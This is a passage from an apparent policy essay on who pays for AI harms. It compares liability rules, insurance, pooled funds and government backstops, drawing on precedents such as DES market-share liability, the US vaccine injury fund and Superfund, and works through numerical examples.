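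Critics also object that the public would subsidize the companies creating the danger. Allen answers that if the optimists are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. But a guarantee has a cost even in years when it isn't used. If the government has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying $79.5 billion, it is giving the industry protection worth about $80 million a year. As Allen acknowledges, the AIUC-led report describes the American terrorism backstop as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and industry oppose protecting AI developers from liability for a similar reason, because they think the fear of liability makes developers manage their risks.

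The nuclear precedent for a government backstop is weaker than supporters suggest, because AI developers evidently do not need one to stay in business. Private companies hesitated to build reactors until Congress limited their liability, whereas AI developers have repeatedly released powerful models with very little insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing their use of AI because they feared errors. Those businesses might welcome better insurance for ordinary mistakes, but that does not justify government cover for catastrophes.

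Allen also warns that China is using state-backed insurance to speed up AI adoption. The AI insurance policies he describes there cover intellectual property, the use of people's images and damage to reputation, so they do not show that a state can insure catastrophic losses either.

The better argument for a backstop is that victims would need the money, and a government would probably have to provide much of it after a disaster anyway, as Japan's did after Fukushima. Agreeing the terms in advance would let the state charge developers for the backstop and make whichever developer was responsible pay first. The right charge is as hard to estimate as the Price-Anderson subsidy, because it depends on the yearly chance of a disaster. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the charge would be about $80 million, but at 1 in 10,000 it would be about $8 million.

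To help with that estimate, the government could sell a small part of its risk as catastrophe bonds, as the American flood insurance programme has done since 2018. The bonds would probably overstate the fair fee, because investors want extra payment for uncertainty, but they would still give officials a price set by people risking their own money.

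## Compensating scattered harms that cannot be traced to one cause

A state backstop would help after one enormous loss but would do nothing for a million people who each lose $500 and never make a claim.

### Why removing fault is not enough

Suppose a company sells a heating additive that slowly corrodes pipes, and a million households each lose $500. To recover its loss, a household needs a lawyer and a chemist's report, which together cost $5,000. Even under strict liability, the household must prove that the additive ruined its pipes, rather than age or hard water.

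A company's product might do $500 of damage to each of a million households. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so if a lawsuit cost $5,000, even a household that was certain to win would lose money by suing. Nobody would sue, so the company would pay nothing for $500 million of damage and would not spend even $1 million on a safer formula.

Strict liability makes a case cheaper because nobody has to pay an expert to explain what a careful company would have done. But if it cuts the cost from $8,000 to $5,000, the household still won't sue. The cost has to fall below $500, or below $300 if the household has only a 60% chance of proving causation. Legal answers to this problem range from class actions, which share the cost of proof among the victims, to funds that require very little proof of causation.

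### Class actions

Suppose a company's product causes $500 of damage to each of a million households. If one lawsuit on behalf of all the households costs $30 million, that is $30 each. Even if the lawyers take a quarter of the damages, each household receives $375, and the prospect of paying $500 million gives the company a reason to change its formula.

American federal courts allow a class action for damages only if the questions the members share outweigh their individual ones. All members share the question of whether the additive corrodes copper, but whether it ruined the pipes has to be answered separately for each house. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because they had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time and many were not ill. Class actions work much better when the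 same false charge appears on every customer's bill.

Contracts can also block class actions. The Concepcions, a California couple, objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. In 2011, the Supreme Court upheld a contract term that made customers bring such claims one at a time in private arbitration. A term like this doesn't bind people who have no contract with the company.

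Victims also often fail to collect compensation. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 study of consumer class actions found that in the median case with a claims process, only 9% of the people notified filed a claim. This matters less for deterrence than for compensation, as long as the unclaimed money does not go back to the company.

### Presumptions of causation

Under a presumption of causation, the claimant proves a few simple facts, and the court then assumes causation unless the defendant disproves it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the defendant loses instead of the claimant. The EU's new Product Liability Directive creates such a presumption for some claims about software. An older example is *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell whose gun it came from, so the court required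 each hunter to prove that it was not his, and held both liable because neither could.

Presumptions can also make a defendant pay for harm it did not cause. Suppose a factory's emissions caused four of a district's fourteen cancers, and each cancer does $700,000 of harm. Under the ordinary rule, the factory pays nothing. If the court presumes causation for all fourteen, the factory pays $9.8 million, although it caused $2.8 million of harm.

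A legislature can reduce the error by narrowing the facts that trigger the presumption. Suppose the presumption covers only people who lived within a mile of the factory for ten years, and that five patients qualify, three of them made ill by the emissions. The factory then pays $3.5 million, much closer to the $2.8 million of harm it caused, but one of the four people it injured gets nothing. Courts could instead award each of the 14 patients 4/14 of their damages, or $200,000. The factory would then pay exactly $2.8 million, but the four people it injured would receive less than a third of their losses.

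### Market-share liability

Presuming who caused a harm is harder when dozens of companies sold the same product. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. Years later, some of the daughters from these pregnancies developed cancer. Perhaps 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and few families could find out which one had made the pills the mother took.

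In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled by four votes to three that daughters of women who had taken the drug DES could recover damages without proving which company had made the pills. They had to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES their mothers might have taken. Each company then owed damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills the mother took.

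Suppose a court sets one woman's damages at $1 million and she sues three companies with 40%, 25% and 15% of the market. They pay $400,000, $250,000 and $150,000. She does not recover the remaining $200,000 because the other manufacturers have closed or she cannot find them. The Supreme Court of California decided in 1988 that each company owes only its own share, so courts there do not scale up the three payments to cover the gap.

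Justice Richardson dissented in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* because the claimants could collect "without any proof that any defendant caused or even probably caused" their injuries. He added that neither side could prove or disprove causation, so the claimants would always win on that point.

He was right about the individual case, but the errors cancel out across many cases. If 1,000 women each have damages of $1 million, the company with 40% of the market probably injured about 400 of them and did $400 million of harm. If it pays each of the 1,000 women 40% of her damages, or $400,000, it also pays $400 million in total. Its incentive to test the drug is therefore about right, even though most of its payments go to women who took another company's pills.

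Market-share liability works only if the products are equally dangerous. If one company's pills had been twice as harmful as the others', its share of the harm would have been larger than its share of the market. In 1997, Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply the rule to lead paint, partly because lead pigments differed in how easily the body absorbs them. Claimants must also be able to sue manufacturers that together held a substantial share of the market. The Supreme Court of California held in 1985 that 10% of national DES sales was not a substantial share, so a woman who could sue only the company with that share could not use the rule.

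### The vaccine injury fund

With a no-fault fund, claimants don't have to sue a company. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. In the late 1970s and 1980s, many parents sued over injuries they blamed on childhood vaccines. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices. Congress created the programme in 1986 to keep vaccines on sale while still compensating claimants.

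The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. A flu shot is therefore taxed at 75 cents, and a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot at $2.25. The rate is the same for every manufacturer, so a company cannot lower it by making a safer vaccine.

Claimants prove causation mainly through a document called the injury table, which lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine and the period in which the first symptom must appear. *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (thevaccinecourt, 2026) gives the examples of four hours for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and 72 hours for encephalopathy (a brain disorder).

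Suppose a man develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, ten days after a flu shot. Under the Vaccine Injury Table, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause if symptoms began 3 to 42 days after the shot. He needs medical records showing the diagnosis and dates. The government can still defeat his claim by proving that something else, such as a recent infection, was the more likely cause. If his symptoms had begun on day 60, the presumption would not apply, and he would need expert evidence that the vaccine was responsible.

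He files his petition against the government in the US Court of Federal Claims. A special master, an officer who acts much like a judge, decides it without a jury, and the petitioner can appeal the decision. If the claim meets minimal requirements, the fund pays his lawyer's reasonable fees even if he loses. The lawyer may not take a share of the award. This removes the cost that stopped the households from suing over their pipes.

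The programme normally covers only injuries whose effects last more than six months or that lead to death or inpatient surgery. An award covers medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The award for a death is $250,000. Congress has never raised these limits, and inflation has reduced their value by about two-thirds.

### Awards, delays and limits on suits

HRSA, the agency that runs the programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 2026. The court had decided 26,670 of them and awarded compensation in almost exactly half. Thousands of the dismissals were claims that vaccines had caused autism, a link for which the programme found no credible evidence. Compensation has become much more common, and 77% of claimants who received a decision in the ten fiscal years to 2025 were paid.

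About 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury. So the fund often pays without anyone deciding causation, which would have been the main issue in a lawsuit.

A petition still takes two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters, and about 3,400 petitions were pending in August, or more than 400 per special master.

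Legal costs have also grown relative to the awards. Lawyers' fees and costs account for about 11% of everything the fund has paid to claimants and their lawyers since 1988, but 31% in fiscal 2025. The average award fell from roughly $860,000 in 2011 to $138,000 in 2025. KFF thinks awards probably fell because the table now includes milder injuries. The government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017, and even a fairly small claim of this kind needs medical records, a lawyer and a decision.

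The fund is financially sound, with a balance of $4.66 billion in September 2025. The tax raised only $131 million that year, while spending was $314 million, but interest and refunds more than covered the difference.

In return for paying the tax, manufacturers get strong protection from lawsuits. An injured person must go through the programme before suing over anything more than a very small loss. Someone who loses there or rejects the award can then sue, but the 1986 Act bars claims for unavoidable side effects of a vaccine that was properly made and carried proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this rules out any claim that the company should have designed a safer vaccine. People can still sue over a contaminated batch or concealed risks.

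Neither the tax nor the threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a manufacturer much reason to improve a vaccine's design. The United States relies instead on the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses vaccines before sale and monitors their safety afterwards.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the programme a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" but gave no evidence. He wants it to cover more injuries, including autism, and some of his allies have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions.

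Because the table presumes causation, adding a condition to it is a financial question as well as a scientific one. If autism were added and 100,000 children a year qualified for $500,000 each, the fund would owe $50 billion a year, and its $4.66 billion would last about five weeks. Kennedy cannot make the change alone, because the law requires review by an expert commission and 180 days of public comment.

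Other proposals would bring back lawsuits. The *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would end manufacturers' protection from these suits. The Republican Liberty Caucus (2026), which supports it and a similar Senate bill, says an injured person could choose between suing and using the fund. People with strong evidence and severe injuries would probably sue, leaving the fund with the doubtful and minor claims. Manufacturers might also raise prices or leave the market, as they did in the 1980s.

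A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would keep the fund and reform it. According to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026), the bill would provide for at least ten special masters, raise the limits on awards, extend the filing deadline from three years to five, and cover Covid-19 vaccines. It would also raise the tax, from $0.75 to $2.20 a dose according to chellee in *The Staggered Clock*, a blog on vaccine claims.

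When a compensation scheme's scope depends on another agency's decisions, delays at that agency can stall the scheme. The programme can cover a new type of vaccine only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends it for routine use, and a dispute over vaccine policy has made it harder to extend. According to *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, a federal court blocked Kennedy's changes to the committee that advises on these recommendations in March 2026, and the committee has been unable to meet since. Moderna's new mRNA flu vaccine avoided the problem because the programme already covered seasonal flu vaccines as a group.

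### The programme for emergencies

Covid-19 vaccines still fall under a separate scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 2005 for vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, and at the same time gave their manufacturers broad immunity from lawsuits.

If the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome had received a Covid-19 vaccine instead of a flu shot, he would have had only one year to file. He would have had to prove causation without a table presumption in his favor. Government medical and legal staff would have decided the claim without a hearing, and other government staff would have reconsidered it if he asked. He would have paid his own lawyer and received nothing for pain and suffering.

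By June 2026, the scheme had decided 8,004 claims of all kinds and found 149 people eligible, fewer than 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Another 6,756 claims were awaiting a decision. KFF counts 81 claims paid by March, about three-quarters of them for less than $10,000. It calculates that the vaccine fund compensates 1.89 claims per million doses, while the scheme has found 0.14 claims eligible per million doses of Covid-19 vaccine.

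We cannot tell from that comparison how many injured people the emergency scheme wrongly refused, because the vaccines cause different injuries and many people filed late or without the necessary records. But the difference in procedure is large enough to explain much of the gap. The emergency scheme also has no levy and depends on money that Congress approves each year.

The health department planned to propose an injury table for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments in November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. A table would make causation easier to prove but would not change the limits on payment or appeal.

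### Superfund and the cost of dividing the bill

The Superfund law of 1980 makes almost everyone connected with a hazardous-waste site strictly liable for the clean-up, including companies whose dumping was legal at the time. If nobody can separate the contributors' shares of the harm, they are usually jointly and severally liable.

Suppose a site costs $30 million to clean up. A chemical company sent 40% of the waste, and 200 small businesses sent 0.01% each. The government can demand the whole $30 million from the chemical company, which can then seek contributions from the others. Each small business owes $3,000, which is less than a lawyer would charge to contest it. ACUS's *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund* (1992) found dry cleaners, hospitals and pizza parlours among the defendants at typical sites.

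*Fixing Superfund* (Dixon, 1994), a study for the research institute RAND, estimated that the companies and other parties held responsible spent 32% of their Superfund money through 1991 on transaction costs. These are the legal and other costs of assigning liability, as opposed to cleaning up. For insurers, the share was 88% of what they paid out between 1986 and 1989. Together, these estimates imply that private parties spent $4.1 billion on transaction costs, or 36% of their total spending of about $11.3 billion.

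Polluters argued with the government over how clean a site had to be, and with each other over how much each should pay. They also fought their insurers over whether old policies covered the bill, and some insurers then fought their reinsurers. These figures come from the programme's early years, when many parties had hired lawyers but not yet started cleanup. Dixon expected the final share to be between 23% and 31%. The average is also a poor guide to any one site, because the share varied considerably between sites (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992, *Superfund and Transaction Costs*).

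The vaccine fund's 11% for lawyers looks much better, although it excludes the cost of the government's own staff and the court. A levy avoids disputes over each company's share because it is charged without establishing who caused which harm. Superfund leads to such disputes, but it also gives companies that expect to pay for their own waste a reason to produce less of it. This incentive can't prevent dumping that ended decades ago, although charging companies for that dumping still raises money.

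Since 1986, Congress has allowed the government to settle early with the smallest contributors, which is cheaper. They pay their share plus a premium and are then protected from further claims. If the premium doubled the payment, each of the 200 businesses would pay $6,000. Taxes on oil and chemicals can also help pay to clean up sites whose polluters have disappeared. Congress let those taxes lapse in 1995 and brought them back from 2022.

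### Fraud with AI-generated content

Suppose criminals use cloned voices to persuade 50,000 people that a relative needs money, and each victim sends $2,000. The victims know what they lost, but the thieves are abroad and nobody knows which company's software made the voices.

Market-share liability would fit voice-cloning fraud badly. DES pills were identical, but one voice tool may refuse to copy a stranger's voice while another may do it for anyone. A tool with 40% of sales might therefore have been used in almost none of the fraud. Courts would also have no facts from which to presume that a particular tool was responsible.

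A levy fits better, but a fund for AI fraud alone would have to decide whether a voice on a phone call was real, and most victims have no recording. It would be simpler to compensate victims of payment fraud whatever tools the thieves used. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer fraud up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Banks can reduce that cost by delaying suspicious payments.

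AI developers could contribute through a levy based on a sample of cases. If investigators found that generated voices or text had played a part in 40% of the sampled losses, the levy could cover some of that 40% without anyone having to trace individual calls. A flat levy would not reward developers for building safeguards, so the rate should be lower for tools that independent testers try and fail to misuse. The levy would still miss free tools that anyone can run at home.

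### Small errors repeated across many decisions

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to assess two million claims a year, and the system underpays 3% of them by $80 each. The 60,000 affected customers lose $4.8 million between them, but few would notice.

This is mainly a job for regulators, because the error is visible only across many decisions. An official can find it by comparing a few thousand of the system's decisions with careful human ones, and can then order the insurer to correct the system and repay everyone it underpaid. No levy is needed when the company responsible is known and can pay. A fine should exceed the amount underpaid, or companies will gain from errors that nobody catches.

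A class action can do the same if someone discovers the pattern and the records identify the victims. Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used a crude automated average rather than AI, the government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they had to repay welfare payments. A class action settlement approved in 2021 gave them A$112 million on top of roughly A$750 million in refunds. It helped that one government department had made all the decisions and kept the records.

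Harm is harder to compensate when hundreds of employers use the same faulty model to reject job applicants. Each employer sees too few decisions to notice a bias, and no applicant can show that a fair system would have chosen her. A regulator could require the developer to test the model on large sets of applications and report the results. Paying every rejected applicant a small sum for the lost chance would cost more to administer than the payments were worth.

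### A copied model of unknown origin

Suppose an AI agent running on a copied model spreads between computers, destroys files on 200,000 of them and costs each owner $400. Investigators find the model's weights but cannot tell who trained it. It might be a modified open model, a stolen one, or one trained on another model's answers.

Under *Sindell*, a DES manufacturer escaped liability if it proved that it had not made the pills that caused the plaintiff's injuries. A similar rule could help here by giving AI developers a reason to mark their models and keep records that could rule them out. But it would weigh most heavily on developers of open models, who cannot show where their copies went. There would also be no sensible way to divide liability among the remaining developers, because download counts are a poor measure of how much damage a model does.

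Holding everyone who might have trained, altered or hosted the copy of the model jointly liable could lead to high legal costs, as it did under Superfund. The ARCH Act's "chain of development" could have this effect after a catastrophe, with each developer paying experts to argue that the model descended from another developer's.

A levy on developers and the cloud companies that run models would work better. If their revenue from AI models were $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough for the $80 million loss in this example. The fund would need something like the vaccine table. It could presume that a certified attack caused the damage if a computer failed in a listed way within, say, 72 hours of contact with the attack. Owners could submit a repair bill online, since a lawyer and a special master would cost more than $400.

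The vaccine programme could rely on clinic records of which vaccine a patient received and when, and on government licensing of that vaccine. An AI fund would often have no record of exposure and no guarantee that anyone had checked the model's safety. It would therefore need rules on tracing and securing models as well as the levy, or it would keep paying for harm that nobody had a reason to prevent.

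### Harms that only look scattered

Ordinary lawsuits can handle some AI harms that affect many people, because each person's injury can be treated individually. If a hospital's chatbot gives 300 patients the wrong dose and 20 suffer liver damage, each of the 20 has a large loss, a medical record and a known defendant. Their claims are still worth pursuing despite the number of victims, and their lawyers can share the cost of experts. A business that loses $3 million because a supplier's AI agent deleted its records can also bring an ordinary lawsuit.

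A compensation fund should not take away victims' right to sue. Congress limited suits against vaccine manufacturers because it feared that they would stop making vaccines, and it could rely on a regulator to check the vaccines' safety. Where either condition is missing, making victims give up their right to sue in return for a share of a levy would mostly protect the companies whose responsibility is easiest to prove.

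## Comparing designs on the same hypothetical AI loss

Suppose an AI developer can pay at most $60 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $300 billion loss. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. Applying five different laws to these illustrative numbers shows how much care each law encourages and how much money victims receive.

The precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, which saves an average of $500,000 a year for each $1 billion the disaster would cost. It is therefore worth $150 million a year to society, three times its cost. The developer counts only its own share of that saving. If it cares only about its average costs, it takes the precaution when its share is more than $50 million a year.

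| Design | Developer's yearly saving | Does it take the precaution? | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, where victims cannot prove the omission | $0 | No | $0 |
| Strict liability with no cap | $30 million | No | $60 billion |
| The same, with $200 billion of compulsory, risk-rated insurance | Up to $130 million | Yes, if insurers can observe it | $260 billion |
| A $16 billion industry pool with an equal cap on liability | At most $8 million | No | $16 billion |
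| Shared residual liability among five equal developers | $30 million, plus $120 million for its rivals | Only if rivals help to pay | $300 billion |

### Negligence and proof

Under negligence law, the developer pays only if victims prove that it should have taken the precaution. Courts can order a company to disclose its records, so the Future of Life Institute overstates the difficulty when it calls this burden impossible because developers make their design and safety choices in private. Even with those records, experts may disagree about what a careful developer would have done.

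If victims could always prove the omission, the precaution would save the developer an expected $60 million a year by removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of having to pay $60 billion. The developer would then take the precaution, which it would not do under strict liability alone. But it would have enough incentive only if victims had more than a five-in-six chance of proving the omission. Even then, victims of a careful developer would receive nothing.

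The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would make proof of carelessness useless against developers that publish safety plans or agree to follow the EU's safety and security requirements. A merely careless developer that qualified would save nothing by taking the precaution, even if victims could prove any failure to take it.

### Strict liability and the developer's own money

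Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer omitted the precaution, but the developer can still lose only $60 billion. Taking the precaution would reduce its expected liability by $30 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer doesn't take it, and victims recover a fifth of their losses. A developer with more than $100 billion to lose would take the precaution. A law could require developers to have that much in assets, but this would prevent some worthwhile work. Partly for this reason, the optimal minimum asset requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm.

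Victims might not collect even the $60 billion. Trout notes that young AI companies mostly own intangible assets, such as algorithms and a brand, and depend on staff who can leave. If half the company's value disappeared in bankruptcy, victims would receive $30 billion. The owners would still lose $60 billion, so they would have the same reason to take care, unless they could rebuild the business under a new name.

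### Insurance that exists and insurers who can see

Adding $200 billion of compulsory insurance changes the developer's decision. A fair premium would be $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. Taking the precaution therefore saves the developer $100 million a year in premiums, as well as the $30 million from protecting its own assets.

The developer gets this saving only if insurers can check that it took the precaution. If they cannot, they charge $200 million either way, and the saving falls back to $30 million. Victims would still receive $260 billion after a disaster, but the disaster would be twice as likely.

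Even a crude premium could discourage a developer from selling a product that is not worth its risk. Suppose the whole risk comes from one product that earns $200 million a year. Under strict liability alone, the developer expects to pay $60 million a year in damages, so it sells the product. With the insurance, it expects to pay $260 million a year in premiums and damages, so it does not sell the product. Trout points out that insurers can charge more for larger operations or riskier uses even when they cannot judge how careful a company is. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could also help insurers judge the risk by giving them summary scores from classified tests of AI models.

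Insurance also helps if the developer is overconfident. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 thinks the precaution saves only $3 million a year of its own money. But an insurer that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 still offers to cut the premium by $100 million.

Finding an insurer to sell the cover is the harder problem. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of commercial insurance in total. With $20 billion of cover, the developer in the example would save $40 million by taking the precaution, which is too little to make it worthwhile, and victims would receive $80 billion. The developer would need more than $40 billion of cover for the precaution to pay for itself.

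Price is also an obstacle. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6% to 10% of the amount insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. At those rates, $200 billion of cover would cost $12 billion to $20 billion a year, at least 60 times the fair premium. He expects the market to fail at amounts much above $500 million. He therefore argues that governments should encourage developers to form a mutual, and should threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if developers don't form one.

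A $200 billion cap on liability would leave the developer with a $100 million saving, which is still enough, but with none of its own money at stake. If insurers could not check the precaution, the developer's saving would therefore fall to zero instead of $30 million.

### The capped pool

A $16 billion pool is about the size of the American nuclear fund. If liability is capped at the same amount, the pool leaves victims worse off than strict liability without a pool and gives the developer less reason to be careful. The developer saves the $8 million only if the pool rewards it for the full reduction in risk. If five developers contribute equally regardless of their precautions, the saving is only $1.6 million.

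The cap is this design's main weakness. Without it, victims could also claim the developer's own $60 billion, bringing the total to $76 billion, and the developer's saving could reach $38 million. A capped pool is better suited to smaller accidents, since this one could pay for a $10 billion loss in full. International nuclear cover can be even smaller than this pool. The minimum amounts that Tran gives for the Paris Convention's three layers add up to €1.5 billion, less than 1% of the loss in this example.

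### Rivals who can bargain

Under shared residual liability, the four rivals pay the $240 billion that the responsible developer cannot. The precaution saves each of the five companies $30 million a year, less than its $50 million cost, so none would buy it alone. If each rival contributed $6 million, the developer would pay the remaining $26 million, and all five would gain.

If the rivals cannot inspect the developer's work or agree on how to split the cost, the developer does not take the precaution, and the scheme improves only compensation.

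If the disaster halved the rivals' assets, they could pay only $120 billion, and victims would receive $180 billion. The precaution would then save the rivals $60 million a year in liability payments and another $60 million in company value, which they had reason to protect anyway. Trout and colleagues call this an implicit shared liability.

### Precautions that limit the damage

Some precautions make a disaster smaller instead of less likely. Suppose the $50 million bought a shutdown system that left the chance at 1 in 1,000 but cut the loss from $300 billion to $150 billion. This would also be worth $150 million a year to society. The developer would save nothing under strict liability alone, because it would lose all $60 billion either way. It would also save nothing under the capped pool.

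With $200 billion of insurance and insurers who could check the system, the developer would save $50 million a year in premiums and $60 million a year in expected payments from its own assets, for a total of $110 million. Under shared residual liability, the rivals would receive the entire $150 million saving, so they would have to pay for the system or force the developer to install it.

Kim and Koh studied this kind of precaution in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and found that the best policy can be to ban the activity for anyone who could not pay in full. A less drastic policy for AI would be for regulators to require shutdown and containment systems.

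### Combining several sources of money

A realistic law would probably need more than one source of money. Friedman notes that insurance can be combined with shared residual liability, so that rivals start paying at a higher level of loss. Suppose the developer has $20 billion of insurance and $60 billion of its own, and its rivals can still pay $120 billion after the disaster. Together, these sources would pay victims $200 billion, and the government could promise the remaining $100 billion.

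The precaution would save the developer $40 million, $10 million less than it costs. But the government could charge the developer a fair fee for its promise, which would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The developer would then save $90 million by taking the precaution, so it would do so even if its rivals contributed nothing. This again works only if officials and insurers can check what the developer has done.

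### Questions for a draft law

Each of these questions comes with a sign that the draft has gone wrong.

1. Trigger: what event brings the law into play? Victims should not have to wait years for a court to decide whether thousands of separate losses count as one catastrophe.

2. Standard: what must a victim prove? Be wary if the proof depends on records that victims have no right to see, or if a developer can escape liability by publishing a document.

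3. Party: who is liable? The draft has named the wrong party if someone else controls the main precautions and has nothing to lose. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, found that making AI operators liable for false outputs can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system.

4. Recourse: from whom can the liable party recover money? A contract should not be able to move the whole loss to a company that could not have prevented it. It is also a bad sign if a company that removed the safeguards would pay nothing.

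5. Security: what money must be in place before the activity begins? A policy from a captive insurer that holds only the developer's own money is not enough. Compulsory insurance without effective liability is another warning sign. As Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out, it probably will not make companies bear the cost of their risks. Tsalidis's ARCH Act has the opposite gap: strict liability without compulsory insurance.

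6. Cap: how does the limit compare with what the liable party owns? A cap below those assets reduces both care and compensation.

7. Pool: who contributes, and when does the pool pay? It is a bad sign if careful and careless members pay the same, or if the pool pays too early. If rivals took over after a fixed sum of $20 billion, a kind of trigger that Friedman considers, the developer's saving would fall from $30 million to $10 million.

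8. Backstop: who pays the rest? A promise of full compensation means little if the draft does not identify the source of the money. The terms are too generous if the state asks for nothing in return. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could demand better security, more disclosure and a fee.

9. Forum: which court hears the claims? Something is wrong if the order in which victims sue decides who gets paid. Sharing $60 billion equally would give every victim 20 cents on the dollar, whereas several courts acting separately might pay the first claimants in full and leave nothing for the rest. The ARCH Act lets victims sue in any competent court.

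10. Time limit: how long do victims have to sue? The limit is too short if it can run out before an injury appears. The ARCH Act allows six years from when a victim discovered the injury or should have done. Insurance also has to last that long. If a one-year policy covered only claims made during that year, later victims would have to rely on the developer's own assets.
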